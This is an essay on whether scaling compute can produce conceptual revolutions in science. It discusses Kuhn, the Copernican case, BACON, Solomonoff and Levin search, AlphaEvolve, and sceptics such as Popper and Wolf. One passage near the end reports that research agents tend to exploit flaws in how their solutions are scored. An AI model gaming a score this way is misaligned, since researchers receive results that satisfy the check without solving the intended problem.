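# Can more computation alone produce conceptual revolutions?

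## What the claim says

A conceptual revolution is a change in the basic concepts of a field, after which researchers reformulate their old questions or drop them. General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, is the usual example. Isaac Newton had treated gravity as a force that pulls bodies towards one another across empty space. In Einstein's theory, matter curves space and time, and falling bodies follow that curvature instead of being pulled by a force.

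Many forecasts of artificial intelligence assume that machines will produce conceptual revolutions if their builders supply enough computing power, or compute. The assumption applies to science, where forecasters hope for new physics and new medicine, and to AI research itself, because present systems may still lack some idea that nobody has had yet. Two people can disagree about the assumption while meaning different things by "revolution" and "more compute", so both terms need defining before the arguments.

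### Normal science and revolutions

Most of the vocabulary comes from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who turned to the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described mature sciences as alternating between long periods of ordinary work, which he called normal science, and occasional upheavals. During normal science, researchers share a *paradigm*, which is a set of theories, instruments, standards and model solutions to imitate. They work on puzzles that the paradigm supplies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares these puzzles to a crossword, whose solver can expect to finish it and already knows what kind of answer to look for.

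An anomaly, in Kuhn's sense, is a result that the paradigm should accommodate but does not. Scientists rarely abandon a theory over one anomaly; they set it aside or explain it away. They start to lose confidence when anomalies accumulate, especially when these cast doubt on equipment or methods that everyday work relies on. Kuhn called this loss of confidence a crisis. Rival proposals then multiply, and if one wins over the community, the field has gone through a revolution and normal science resumes within the new paradigm.

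Kuhn denied that scientists have a rule for when to give up the old framework or which new one to choose, and he thought that the standards for judging theories change along with the theories. Many of Newton's contemporaries found his account of gravity poor because it offered no mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that once physicists had accepted his account, they no longer held the lack of a mechanism against later theories of the same form. A machine that scores new ideas by a field's existing standards might therefore give low scores to the very ideas that would change those standards.

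Kuhn's best-known case is the move from Ptolemy to Copernicus. In the second century Ptolemy placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and described each planet's path as a combination of circles. His predictions were good but never perfect, and his successors spent centuries trying to remove the discrepancies. By Kuhn's account, their corrections added complexity faster than accuracy, until leading astronomers of the early sixteenth century could see that the framework was failing. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a system with the Sun at the centre, which made the Earth one planet among others. This changed the concepts of astronomy without a leap in accuracy, since Kuhn rated Ptolemy's planetary predictions as good as those of Copernicus.

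The astronomer and historian Owen Gingerich looked for this crisis and did not find it. In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), he calculated where the planets were in the sixteenth century and compared the results with the printed tables of the time. Errors for Mars reached about five degrees in tables from before Copernicus and nearly as much in tables based on Copernicus's numbers. In an early comparison by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, according to Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, the older theory did better for Venus and Saturn and the newer one for Mars and Jupiter. Gingerich also found no layers of added circles. The tables in use around 1500 were based on Ptolemy's original scheme, and Copernicus needed 18 circles for motions in longitude, compared with Ptolemy's 15. On this reading, Copernicus was attracted to a better design, in which the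 relative sizes of the planets' orbits are fixed and astronomers can no longer adjust them one by one.

Gingerich's figures weaken the example more than the general account, because Kuhn had other cases, including the confusion in chemistry before Antoine Lavoisier and the failed attempts to detect the ether, the supposed medium for light. The disagreement still matters for compute, because if revolutions grow out of accumulated failure in ordinary work, machines that speed up that work should reach the failures sooner. But Gingerich saw no astronomical reason why someone could not have defended a Sun-centred system centuries before Copernicus did. Believers in compute will take that as evidence that more thinking would have found the idea earlier, while sceptics will reply that fourteen centuries of thinking by astronomers had not been enough.

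Historians also dispute how sharp such breaks are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), it remains controversial whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever happened. The article cites the historian Steven Shapin, who opened a book on the seventeenth century with the words "There was no such thing as the Scientific Revolution", and a line of scholars going back to Pierre Duhem who found that the supposed revolutionaries worked partly within older traditions and relied heavily on their predecessors. Gingerich recounts in *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse* that opinion swung behind Copernicus only after Galileo had seen Venus through a telescope going through all the phases of the Moon, which Ptolemy's arrangement rules out. These disputes are mostly about how quickly and cleanly concepts change, and a change that takes seventy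 years and borrows from earlier work still counts as conceptual.

### Three grades of discovery

In the 1770s the English chemist Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen, but he thought it was ordinary air with less phlogiston than usual. Phlogiston was the substance that chemists then believed burning materials released. Lavoisier worked with the same gas and built a new theory of combustion around it. Kuhn used the case to argue that a discovery involves recognising both that something exists and what it is. Two people can therefore make the same finding even if only one of them has the new concept.

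*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into three grades: new results, new laws and new frameworks. A new result is a solution, prediction or device within known theory. The paper's example is the Schwarzschild metric, a solution of Einstein's equations that describes space and time around a single spherical mass. A new law is an equation or regularity that fits the facts but doesn't yet have deeper principles behind it, like Johannes Kepler's laws of planetary motion before Newton. A new framework, such as general relativity, supplies the concepts or mathematical language from which laws and results can be derived, and a conceptual revolution requires one.

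The boundaries between the grades are not sharp, as Shalyt and colleagues warn. Schwarzschild's solution was formally just a result, yet it revealed black holes and changed how physicists understood general relativity. Kepler believed he was doing physics and would have objected to being told that he had merely fitted curves to Tycho's observations.

The scale measures how new a discovery's concepts are, not how hard or useful the discovery was. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the folded shape of a protein, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but on this scale it counts as a new result. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) similarly distinguishes essentially computational achievements such as AlphaFold from ideas such as natural selection, which people can grasp when they are put into words and then build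 on. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. Many new results might achieve that without a single new framework. Likewise, someone who predicts that AI will transform medicine may be right even if no conceptual revolution takes place.

### What adding compute means

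Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model scores better at some task. Longer training, usually with more data and a larger model, produces a different and more capable system. Djajadikerta recounts in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, played millions of games against itself and reached a superhuman level within a day.

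Developers can also leave a finished model unchanged and let it work longer on one problem, trying an approach, checking it and starting again. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had solved a combinatorics problem he had been working on for several weeks. The model took a few hours and about thirty rounds of exploration, according to Jeannot.

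More computation can also mean running more copies of the same model side by side. Jeannot counts this among the real advantages of AI in science because it allows work on a scale that no human workforce could sustain.

The effect of extra compute depends on how it is used. Running more copies of a model works very well for a job that divides into parts, such as screening ten thousand candidate materials, but does little for a chain of reasoning in which every step waits for the one before. Copies also share their training, and so their blind spots. Jeannot points out that when the system that produced a result and the system that verifies it come from the same model, an error that one misses is likely to get past the other. The same concern applies to new ideas. If one copy would practically never propose that space is curved, a million copies may not propose it either, although chance variation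 between runs improves the odds somewhat. Djajadikerta suggests running populations of AI agents under different working conditions, such as small isolated teams and large connected ones, to find out which produces more reorganisation of concepts. Of the three uses of compute, only training changes the model, though developers can train the next model on what the present one found.

### How much is being claimed

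"Compute will produce conceptual revolutions" can stand for any of these statements, the weakest first:

- In principle, a machine with unlimited compute could produce a new framework.
- With an amount of compute that people could really build, some method would produce one, though nobody need know the method yet.
- Scaling today's methods will produce one. Scaling here means enlarging compute, data and model size while keeping the method essentially the same.

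Whoever accepts a statement lower on the list is committed to those above it, and the reverse does not hold.

The in-principle version of the claim is almost trivially true for any theory that can be written down. A program that printed every possible text of 10,000 characters, using an alphabet of 30 symbols, would print a short exposition of general relativity. It would also print about 10^14,771 texts, and nothing would mark the right one. Shalyt and colleagues write that "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space", where the search space is the set of candidates a procedure can express and try. The hard part is picking out the candidate worth pursuing, so the in-principle claim helps little with forecasting.

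The main argument for the version with feasible compute is that human beings have already produced conceptual revolutions. Einstein's brain was a finite physical system and it arrived at general relativity, so some finite process can. That seems right, but Einstein also drew on two centuries of mechanics and astronomy and on other people's mathematics, and knowing that such a process exists doesn't tell us how to build it.

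Forecasts that give dates generally depend on the claim about scaling today's methods, because nobody can predict when an unknown method will arrive. Sceptics usually attack this claim too. Djajadikerta rejects it because systems trained to predict existing data, he argues, stay within the vocabulary of that data. Jeannot regards the matter as open but finds little support for the claim in the evidence so far. An O'Reilly essay takes a middle position, arguing that AI is close to being able to do normal science, but that an AI that creates new paradigms might require a new paradigm of its own. If so, the claim about scaling would be false, but the claim about feasible compute would be unaffected. Many disputes likewise mix the two claims, as one side points to the human brain and the other to the failings of current language models, and both could be right.

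The word "merely", as in "merely adding compute", is also ambiguous. Suppose a company sets a hundred thousand copies of a model to work on AI research. After a year the copies devise a better learning algorithm, the company trains a successor with it, and the successor produces a theory that unites general relativity with quantum physics. Compute was enough if "merely" is read broadly, to mean that people stop supplying ideas but the machines may supply as many as they can. On the narrow reading, the method must stay fixed throughout, so compute was not enough, because the original method never produced the theory at any size and a new idea about learning was needed.

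The broad reading is much easier to satisfy, and anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development is relying on it. If the better algorithm is a new result, an improvement within what the field already understands, then systems that are good at finding new results may well find it. But if it requires a new framework for thinking about learning, the argument is circular, because finding the algorithm would already take the ability that the argument is meant to explain.

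Compute never works entirely alone. AlphaZero could use the rules of chess to check automatically which games it had won. Djajadikerta points out that science has no such check. For example, when Einstein published special relativity in 1905, his theory and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory fitted the known measurements about equally well.

### Returns to intelligence

Compute has to produce cognitive work, and that work then has to produce discoveries. The phrase "returns to intelligence" refers to the second step, and means how much more someone achieves in a domain for a given increase in cognitive ability or cognitive work. Chess has high returns over a long range, since a strong player beats a weak one, a grandmaster beats the strong player, and AlphaZero beats the grandmaster. Returns diminish when each further increase of the same size adds less than the last.

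Returns to intelligence can also stop. They are non-instrumental when extra intelligence no longer helps to achieve the goal. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can learn never to lose, and even the most intelligent opponent can then do no better than draw.

The value of more intelligence depends on the goal as well as the domain. In London's cholera outbreak of 1849, the statistician William Farr found that deaths fell as the ground rose. He blamed bad air collecting in low places, but the low districts were in fact closer to the contaminated Thames. Djajadikerta argues that a machine trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but could not have derived the idea of a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded anything of the kind. If so, more intelligence would have helped a lot with forecasting deaths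 but hardly at all with finding the cause, until microscopes and culture dishes supplied new facts. But the physician John Snow was already arguing in 1849 that cholera travelled in water, without having identified a microbe, so better reasoning about the existing evidence did get part of the way to the cause.

People disagree about what, if anything, would prevent more computation alone from producing conceptual revolutions. Some hold that discovery is a search through possible theories, so enough computation will succeed. Others reply that a genuinely new concept can't be expressed in the terms the search uses. A third group thinks that progress depends on how quickly evidence arrives, so faster thinking mostly means a longer wait for the next experiment. Still others grant that intelligence helps but expect each increase to bring a smaller gain, until in some domains it brings none.

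## The view that discovery is search and computation suffices

Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American economist who helped to found AI research, thought that scientists make discoveries the same way people solve puzzles. A puzzle has a starting position, some permitted moves and a goal, and the solver explores the positions that the moves can reach, which Simon called the problem space. He thought that a scientist looking for a law explores a space of possible laws, and that a suitably programmed computer can do the same. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) therefore concluded that discovery needs no theory of its own. On his account, even insight is just recognition, as when a chess master sees a familiar pattern on the board and recalls a good reply.

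A revolution, however, usually lacks the clear goal that a puzzle has. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) raised this difficulty themselves in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*. Charles Darwin was looking only for some order in a confusing mass of facts about species and fossils, and nobody before Lavoisier could have defined the "problem of combustion". Simon and his colleagues answered that a large, vague problem breaks down into smaller ones, which ordinary methods can solve.

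Simon later added that scientists also search among possible problems, instruments and ways of representing a subject. His example came from 1935, when, as a student, he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between playground maintenance and the salaries of activity leaders. Economic theory had taught him that officials would divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same benefit. He was surprised to see no sign that anyone was doing this. That led him to ask how people decide when they can't work out the best choice, a question he worked on for 52 years. Simon thought a program could use surprise in the same way. He and Deepak Kulkarni had built one, KEKADA, that searches for an explanation when it gets a result it did not predict.

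Simon's approach also gives a different account of Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary science. Experts in a familiar field use what Simon and colleagues call strong methods, which are tailored to that field. Novices fall back on weak methods, such as changing an earlier attempt and checking whether it has improved. Weak methods need little knowledge, so they work almost anywhere, though slowly. Everyone is a novice when facing unfamiliar problems, so revolutionary science depends more on trial and error than normal science does. If that is right, a machine that can do a great deal of trial and error should be especially useful for revolutions.

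### Kepler's third law by heuristic search

The main evidence came from BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the 1970s. BACON.4 searches tables of measurements for laws using heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. If a quantity has the same value in every row, the program records a law. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio, and if one falls as the other rises, it computes their product. It then treats each ratio or product as another measured quantity.

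Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. The first two columns of figures below come from HyperPhysics' *Planetary Data*, with distances in units of the Earth's distance and periods in years. The other columns are calculated from these two.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
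| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.523 | 1.88 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.205 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.284 | 1.003 |

D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That quantity rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies it by D/P to get D³/P², which is almost the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law says it should be.

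The heuristics saved some work even here. If each variable can be raised to any whole-number power from −3 to 3, there are 48 combinations to try, and BACON.4 needed three. With ten measured quantities there would be about 282 million, so a searcher without heuristics would soon struggle. The figures also vary by about half a percent, so a program must tolerate some error to find the law. BACON.4 could ignore only small amounts of noise.

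BACON.4 could also introduce quantities that were not in its data. In one experiment, Simon and colleagues gave it the names of blocks joined in pairs by a spring and each block's acceleration after release. For block A, the ratio of the accelerations was 1.20 with block B and 0.80 with block C. The program stored these numbers as properties of B and C. For B paired with C, the ratio was 0.667, which is 0.80 divided by 1.20. One number for each block, which physicists call mass, therefore accounts for the ratio in every pair. By similar steps the program arrived at electrical resistance, specific heat and the refractive index.

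Simon and colleagues also cited AM, a program by Douglas Lenat that worked in mathematics and had no data to fit. It started with about 115 concepts from set theory and rules for judging which concepts were interesting. In roughly an hour of computing, it reached the natural numbers, arithmetic, prime numbers and the conjecture that every number has a unique factorisation into primes. But Lenat had written hundreds of rules by hand, and critics of BACON objected that its programmers had given it the right variables. Simon and colleagues judged both programs reasonably free of such help. They conceded that neither program had found anything unknown to science, and that until one did, people could say the programmers had put the knowledge in.

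Later work relies less on hand-written rules. Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, trained a neural network on 3,665 simulated weekly positions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, covering the years of Copernicus's life. The network had to compress a pair of starting positions into a few internal numbers, learn an equation for how those numbers change, and use both to reproduce the positions at 50 successive moments. Two internal numbers were enough. These were combinations of the angles of the Earth and Mars around the Sun, and each changed at a constant rate.

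An optimiser thus replaced an Earth-centred description with a Sun-centred one, which is close to what Copernicus did. Its task was easier than his because the simulated planets moved at constant speed in perfect circles, so two angles described them exactly. The researchers also knew which angles to look for when they interpreted the result.

Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, modelled Einstein's route to the relativity of time as program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that satisfies given constraints. Their model suggests that a conceptual change can be written as a series of formal steps. But they derived the rules for those steps from the history of Einstein's reasoning, so the model is weak evidence that a machine would have found the same route in 1905.

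### Searching every possible program

BACON could express only a narrow range of laws. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) worked out what a searcher could achieve if it considered every theory a computer can express. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* dates his first report to November 1960.

In Solomonoff induction, the observations are a string of 0s and 1s, and a theory is a program that prints the string. Each program gets a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Shorter programs therefore count for more, in keeping with Ockham's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation. In Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, the probability of a string x is the sum

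P(x) = Σ 2^−|s|

where s runs over all the programs whose output begins with x, without superfluous bits at the end, and |s| is the length of each. To predict the next symbol, one compares the probability of x followed by 0 with that of x followed by 1. In effect, every program that has been right so far gets a vote in proportion to its weight.

Solomonoff proved that this method learns quickly. If the process generating the data has a description of k bits, the expected total of the squared errors in the method's predicted probabilities is at most about 0.35k, however long the sequence. For a 100-bit process, that bound is about 35, even after a billion observations, so the errors must shrink toward zero.

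The guarantee covers theories with very strange concepts. A program that computes the orbits of planets from curved space is a string of bits, and so is one that uses a concept nobody has thought of. Any theory that can run on a computer is somewhere in the search space. This is the best reply believers in search have to the claim that new concepts lie outside any space a machine could explore.

However, no machine can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify them all in advance (the halting problem). Solomonoff was untroubled and compared his method to planning a route through many cities, where planners can always tell which of two routes is shorter without knowing the shortest one.

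In 1973, Leonid Levin, a Soviet-born computer scientist, published a search method that can handle programs that never finish. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) describes it as a way to invert a known function, which means finding an input that gives a required output. The search runs in rounds, each twice as long as the last. In each round, a program of L bits gets a fraction 2^−L of the time, and the search stops it when that time runs out. If a program finishes, the search checks its answer.

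A program that needs t seconds will therefore finish once a round lasts 2^L × t seconds. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the corresponding bound for a universal solver:

T ≤ 2^L × t

Here t is the time the best specialised program takes, L is that program's length in bits, and T is the time the universal solver takes. If the best program is 20 bits long and takes one second, the universal solver needs at most about 12 days. This slowdown factor depends only on the program's length, so it stays the same for larger instances of the problem. One general method can thus solve any checkable problem as fast as the best specialised program, apart from a fixed factor, though that factor can be astronomically large.

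### Discovery as compression

Solomonoff's weights favour short descriptions, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber explained discovery as the search for them. Zahavy's *LLMs can't jump* (2026) summarises his view as the claim that scientists look for a simple program that concisely explains their observations. Kepler's third law, for example, lets an astronomer record only the planets' distances and calculate their periods with one line of algebra, instead of recording both for every planet. The saving grows with each new planet or moon, though the astronomer must add one constant for each central body.

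Newton's law of gravity compresses the observations further, because Kepler's laws follow from it and it also covers falling bodies and tides. On this view a conceptual revolution is an unusually large gain in compression, which might require throwing away the old description and starting again. To motivate the search, Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding a machine for the rate at which its compression improves, so that it seeks out observations it is getting better at compressing. The machine gets no reward from pure noise, which can't be compressed, or from familiar facts, which it has already compressed.

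Compression also provides a score for theories, which is the length of the theory plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the data exactly. A lower score is better, so an elaborate theory that fits perfectly can score worse than a simple one that leaves small errors. Zahavy describes the view in order to reject it, arguing that Newton's theory had left so few errors by Einstein's time that replacing it would have improved compression very little.

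### The cost of blind search

A search that is guaranteed to succeed eventually is of little use if it takes too long. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The table shows how long it would take to try every string of a given length at 10^18 trials a second, a generous rate, since each trial means running a program and checking its output.

| Length of theory | Number of trials | Time at 10^18 trials a second |
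|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | about 1 second |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 14 days |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 120 bits | 1.3 × 10^36 | 42 billion years |

A hundred bits can encode only about 20 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols, whereas an exposition of 10,000 characters takes about 49,000 bits. A compact program for the equations of general relativity would be much shorter than such an exposition, but it could hardly fit in 20 characters unless its language already contained most of the mathematics.

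Faster machines barely help, because ten times as much compute extends the search by only 3.3 bits, less than one character, and a million times as much by about 20 bits. Blind search therefore fails in practice for any theory of interesting length. This objection has little force against people who believe in search today, since hardly any of them propose to search blindly. They want to train a machine on what people already know, so that it tries promising candidates first.

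### Guidance from past solutions

A searcher's prior rates some candidates as more likely than others, and the order in which it tries them depends on those ratings. Solomonoff calculated that if testing a solution takes time t and the prior gives it probability p, Levin's search finds it in about t/p. Each bit of guidance doubles p and so halves the search time. For a 100-bit theory, 50 bits of guidance would reduce the search time from 40,000 years to about a thousandth of a second at the same rate of trials.

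A guided search would go through candidates more slowly, because each one takes more computation to produce. If a language model needs a trillion times as much computation to write a candidate as a blind search needs to list one, its guidance must cut the number of candidates tried by more than a factor of a trillion, or about 40 bits, to reduce the total computation.

Solomonoff wanted the machine to learn how to guide its search from a series of progressively harder problems. After each success it would compress the new solution together with the earlier ones, so that useful parts became short to write and the next search would try them sooner. He also wanted the machine to keep failed theories, because scientists often build new theories from pieces of failed ones. Simon similarly thought that an explanation of any discovery must start from everything already known and account only for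 the next step.

Achille and Soatto derived a limit on how much such learning can help. For a solution h and training data D, the greatest possible speed-up satisfies

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D)

where I(h : D) is the number of bits by which knowing the data shortens the description of the solution. Suppose a theory takes 100 bits to describe from scratch but only 40 bits for someone who knows the existing literature. The data are then worth 60 bits, and 2^40 candidates remain, about a trillion. At a million trials a second, the search would take less than two weeks.

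Under the formula, the dispute about revolutions becomes a question of how many bits of a new framework are still missing after a machine has learned everything on record. Before Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907, the record already included the geometry of curved spaces, James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields, and precise evidence that bodies of different mass fall at the same rate. Believers in search can argue that the missing part was short, but nobody has measured it. A prior can also mislead, since a model that has learned from thousands of texts that space is flat may try curved space later than a blind search would.

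Proponents see large language models as the learned prior that Solomonoff wanted. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius argues that fitting a large network to data may roughly approximate Solomonoff's method, though he admits the argument involves "a lot of hand waving". Proponents can also cite "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods backed by growing computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Learned guidance replaces the rules that Langley and Lenat had to write by hand.

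But a larger machine won't necessarily learn to guide its search better. Achille and Soatto show that, given unlimited time, a system can solve every problem whose solutions can be checked by brute force, without learning anything. They warn that as models grow, rising accuracy may partly reflect exhaustive search, and they recommend measuring success per unit of time or compute. By that measure, a model that solves a problem after a million attempts shows less insight than one that solves it after ten, even though both get the same benchmark score.

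### Candidates from a model, scores from a program

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, combines a learned prior with an automatic check. For example, if the task is to fit as many equal circles as possible into a square, a language model writes a short program that places the circles. A separate evaluator runs the program, checks that no circles overlap and counts them. The system keeps the highest-scoring programs and shows some of them to the model, which writes variations, and this cycle repeats many times. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, worked the same way.

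The method resembles natural selection, except that the variations aren't blind. Most random changes to a program break it, but a language model has been trained on enough code to make changes that usually run and often make sense. In terms of the search argument, the model supplies the prior and the evaluator tests for success.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the company's science programme, regards many of the hardest scientific problems as problems of search and reasoning at their core. Kohli (2026) reports in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that the team tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. These are the developer's own figures, but others can check the improvements because the system's answers are readable programs. On the three-grade scale,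 the improvements are new results.

AlphaProof, from the same company, also trains on its own successes. It searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step, and learns from each verified proof to improve its next search. This is close to Solomonoff's plan for learning from solved problems. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

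By 2026 general-purpose models could run a similar loop without such specialised machinery. In one of many mathematical results from AI systems that year, Claude Opus 4.6 solved Knuth's combinatorics problem in about thirty rounds of exploration. Thirty is tiny next to 2^40, so the solution must have depended mostly on the model's prior.

All these systems depend on a score that a computer can check. Models make frequent mistakes, but most are harmless because the system checks candidates automatically and discards the bad ones, which no human team could do for a million proposals. A graded score also guides the search, because a program that packs 30 circles is a better starting point for the next attempt than one that packs 28. If a check can only pass or fail a complete answer, a near miss fails just as nonsense does, so the model has to get close to a correct answer without that guidance.

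Outside mathematics and computing, checks are slower or less reliable. Kohli describes GNoME, a system that proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. Its developers could screen so many because they had trained a network to approximate the known laws of quantum chemistry, which take a lot of computation to apply directly. Laboratories still have to make and test the promising materials. This screening was possible only because physicists had already found the laws that the network approximates, and a search for new fundamental laws would have no such check.

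A search can also exploit flaws in how its solutions are scored. Kohli reports that as research agents become more powerful, they tend to find solutions that break assumptions the scientists never stated. The scientists then have to define their problem more precisely. But before a revolution, nobody has a precise definition of the problem, as Simon's own examples of Darwin and combustion show.

### What the argument proves and leaves open

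Solomonoff and Levin showed that a mechanical procedure, given unlimited time, will find any theory that can be written as a program and checked by a computer. For such theories, this establishes the weakest of the three claims about compute and revolutions, the one about what is possible in principle. The claim about feasible compute also depends on the premise that a learned prior leaves only a short search. The successes in mathematics support that premise for new results, but they provide little evidence about how much of a new framework the prior would lack.

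It is also uncertain whether anyone could define the score. Compression is the natural candidate because it needs no human judge, but it might not have favored Copernicus's system in 1543. His system needed a few more circles than Ptolemy's and was hardly more accurate, so it would have scored better only if fixing the relative sizes of the orbits saved more bits than the extra circles added.

That comparison depends partly on the language used to write the theories. A description that is short in one programming language may be long in another, and Solomonoff accepted that the choice of language is subjective. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters once there is plenty of data. But a new framework often has little evidence at first, so those extra bits can determine which theory the comparison favours, and a language built around the old concepts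 may make the new theory look needlessly long. Solomonoff's remedy was to let the machine revise its language after each problem it solves. A sceptic will doubt that revisions made to suit the existing framework's problems would lead to a language in which curved space is the simpler idea.

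## The view that new concepts lie outside the search

A search works on a description that somebody has already chosen. BACON found Kepler's third law in a table with columns for distance and period, and its critics think whoever picked those columns had already done the hard part.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter, who worked on computer models of perception and analogy, made this objection in *High-level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992). In sentences excerpted in Harkness's *Salient Sentence Summary*, they accuse BACON's developers of unintended "20-20 hindsight". Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, and nobody had told him that two columns of numbers would be enough. He published the law in 1619, in a book that also assigned musical scales to the planets, and he had earlier tried to explain the spacing of the orbits by fitting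 regular solids, such as the cube, between them.

Chalmers and his colleagues rejected the defence that a separate module might turn a messy situation into a tidy table and pass it to BACON. They argued that perceiving and reasoning can't be separated, even in principle, because people describe the same situation differently depending on what they are trying to do. They did not conclude that computers can't form such descriptions, and they described a program of their own that built its descriptions as it went along in a small artificial world.

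### What BACON was given to work with

Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, compared BACON's inputs with the data that people had at the time. For Kepler's law, the first version of the program received data on three imaginary planets at distances of 1, 4 and 9, with periods of 1, 8 and 27, which fit the law exactly. A later version handled real planetary data.

The optics case is worse. When light passes from air into water, the sine of its angle in air divided by the sine of its angle in water is always the same number. BACON.4's programmers had it examine the sines, so it only had to find that their ratio was constant. Its table also included light entering water from a vacuum, an experiment nobody could perform in the early seventeenth century, and a sine of 1.152, although no angle has a sine above 1.

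Historically, people looking for the law had a table that Ptolemy compiled in the second century, or a later version of it by the medieval scholar Witelo. Heeffer found that a quadratic formula fits Ptolemy's figures perfectly. The formula is r = 0.825i − 0.0025i², where i is the angle in air and r is the angle in water, both in degrees. The last column below gives the values from the sine law, with a refractive index of 1.33.

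| Angle in air | Ptolemy's angle in water | Quadratic formula | Sine law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| 50 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| 80 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 47.8 |

Ptolemy had apparently smoothed his measurements by making each increment half a degree smaller than the one before, a technique that Babylonian astronomers used. A program looking for the best fit would therefore have chosen the quadratic and missed the true law. Kepler, who came close to finding the sine law, spotted the half-degree pattern in Witelo's table and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his results. He couldn't have concluded this from the numbers alone, without knowing something about how people make tables.

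*Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* reports that this version of BACON could identify and ignore irrelevant variables and define its own theoretical terms. But the relevant variables still had to be in the table. I think the criticism rules out BACON as evidence that a program can make a discovery like Kepler's unaided, though it doesn't weaken the claim that some other program could. Heeffer himself accepts that scientific discovery is a kind of problem solving.

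### Guesses and questions

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) had a more general reason to doubt that rules produce discoveries. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he held that scientists can use logic to test a theory once someone has proposed it, but that no logical method leads to new theories. In his view, scientists guess and then try to refute their guesses. Heeffer quotes Popper's claim that a theory of induction is "superfluous".

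BACON was supposed to derive theories from tables of data, which no procedure can do if Popper was right. His account fits search in general much better, because a machine that generates candidates and discards the failures is also guessing and refuting. The British physicist David Deutsch built on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that all knowledge grows from conjecture and criticism. Deutsch thinks a computer could do whatever a brain does, including create new theories. But he expects this to require a philosophical advance in understanding how conjecture works, which more computing power will not provide.

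Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, makes a similar complaint about language models in *The Einstein AI model*. He was responding to a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf recalls that he was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, but was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who couldn't invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks it is a mistake to picture Einstein as an even better student, because a good student accepts what the textbooks say. Copernicus proposed that the Earth moves "despite all his training dataset", as Wolf puts it.

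Wolf concludes that present methods will produce "yes-men on servers". He notes that the hardest AI tests consist of difficult questions with known answers, the kind of exam he was good at himself. Defenders of AI often cite move 37, a surprising and effective move that DeepMind's AlphaGo made in a 2016 Go match. Wolf still sees the move as a top student's answer to a question set by the rules of the game. He considers inventing a game like Go the bigger challenge, Fortune (2025) reports.

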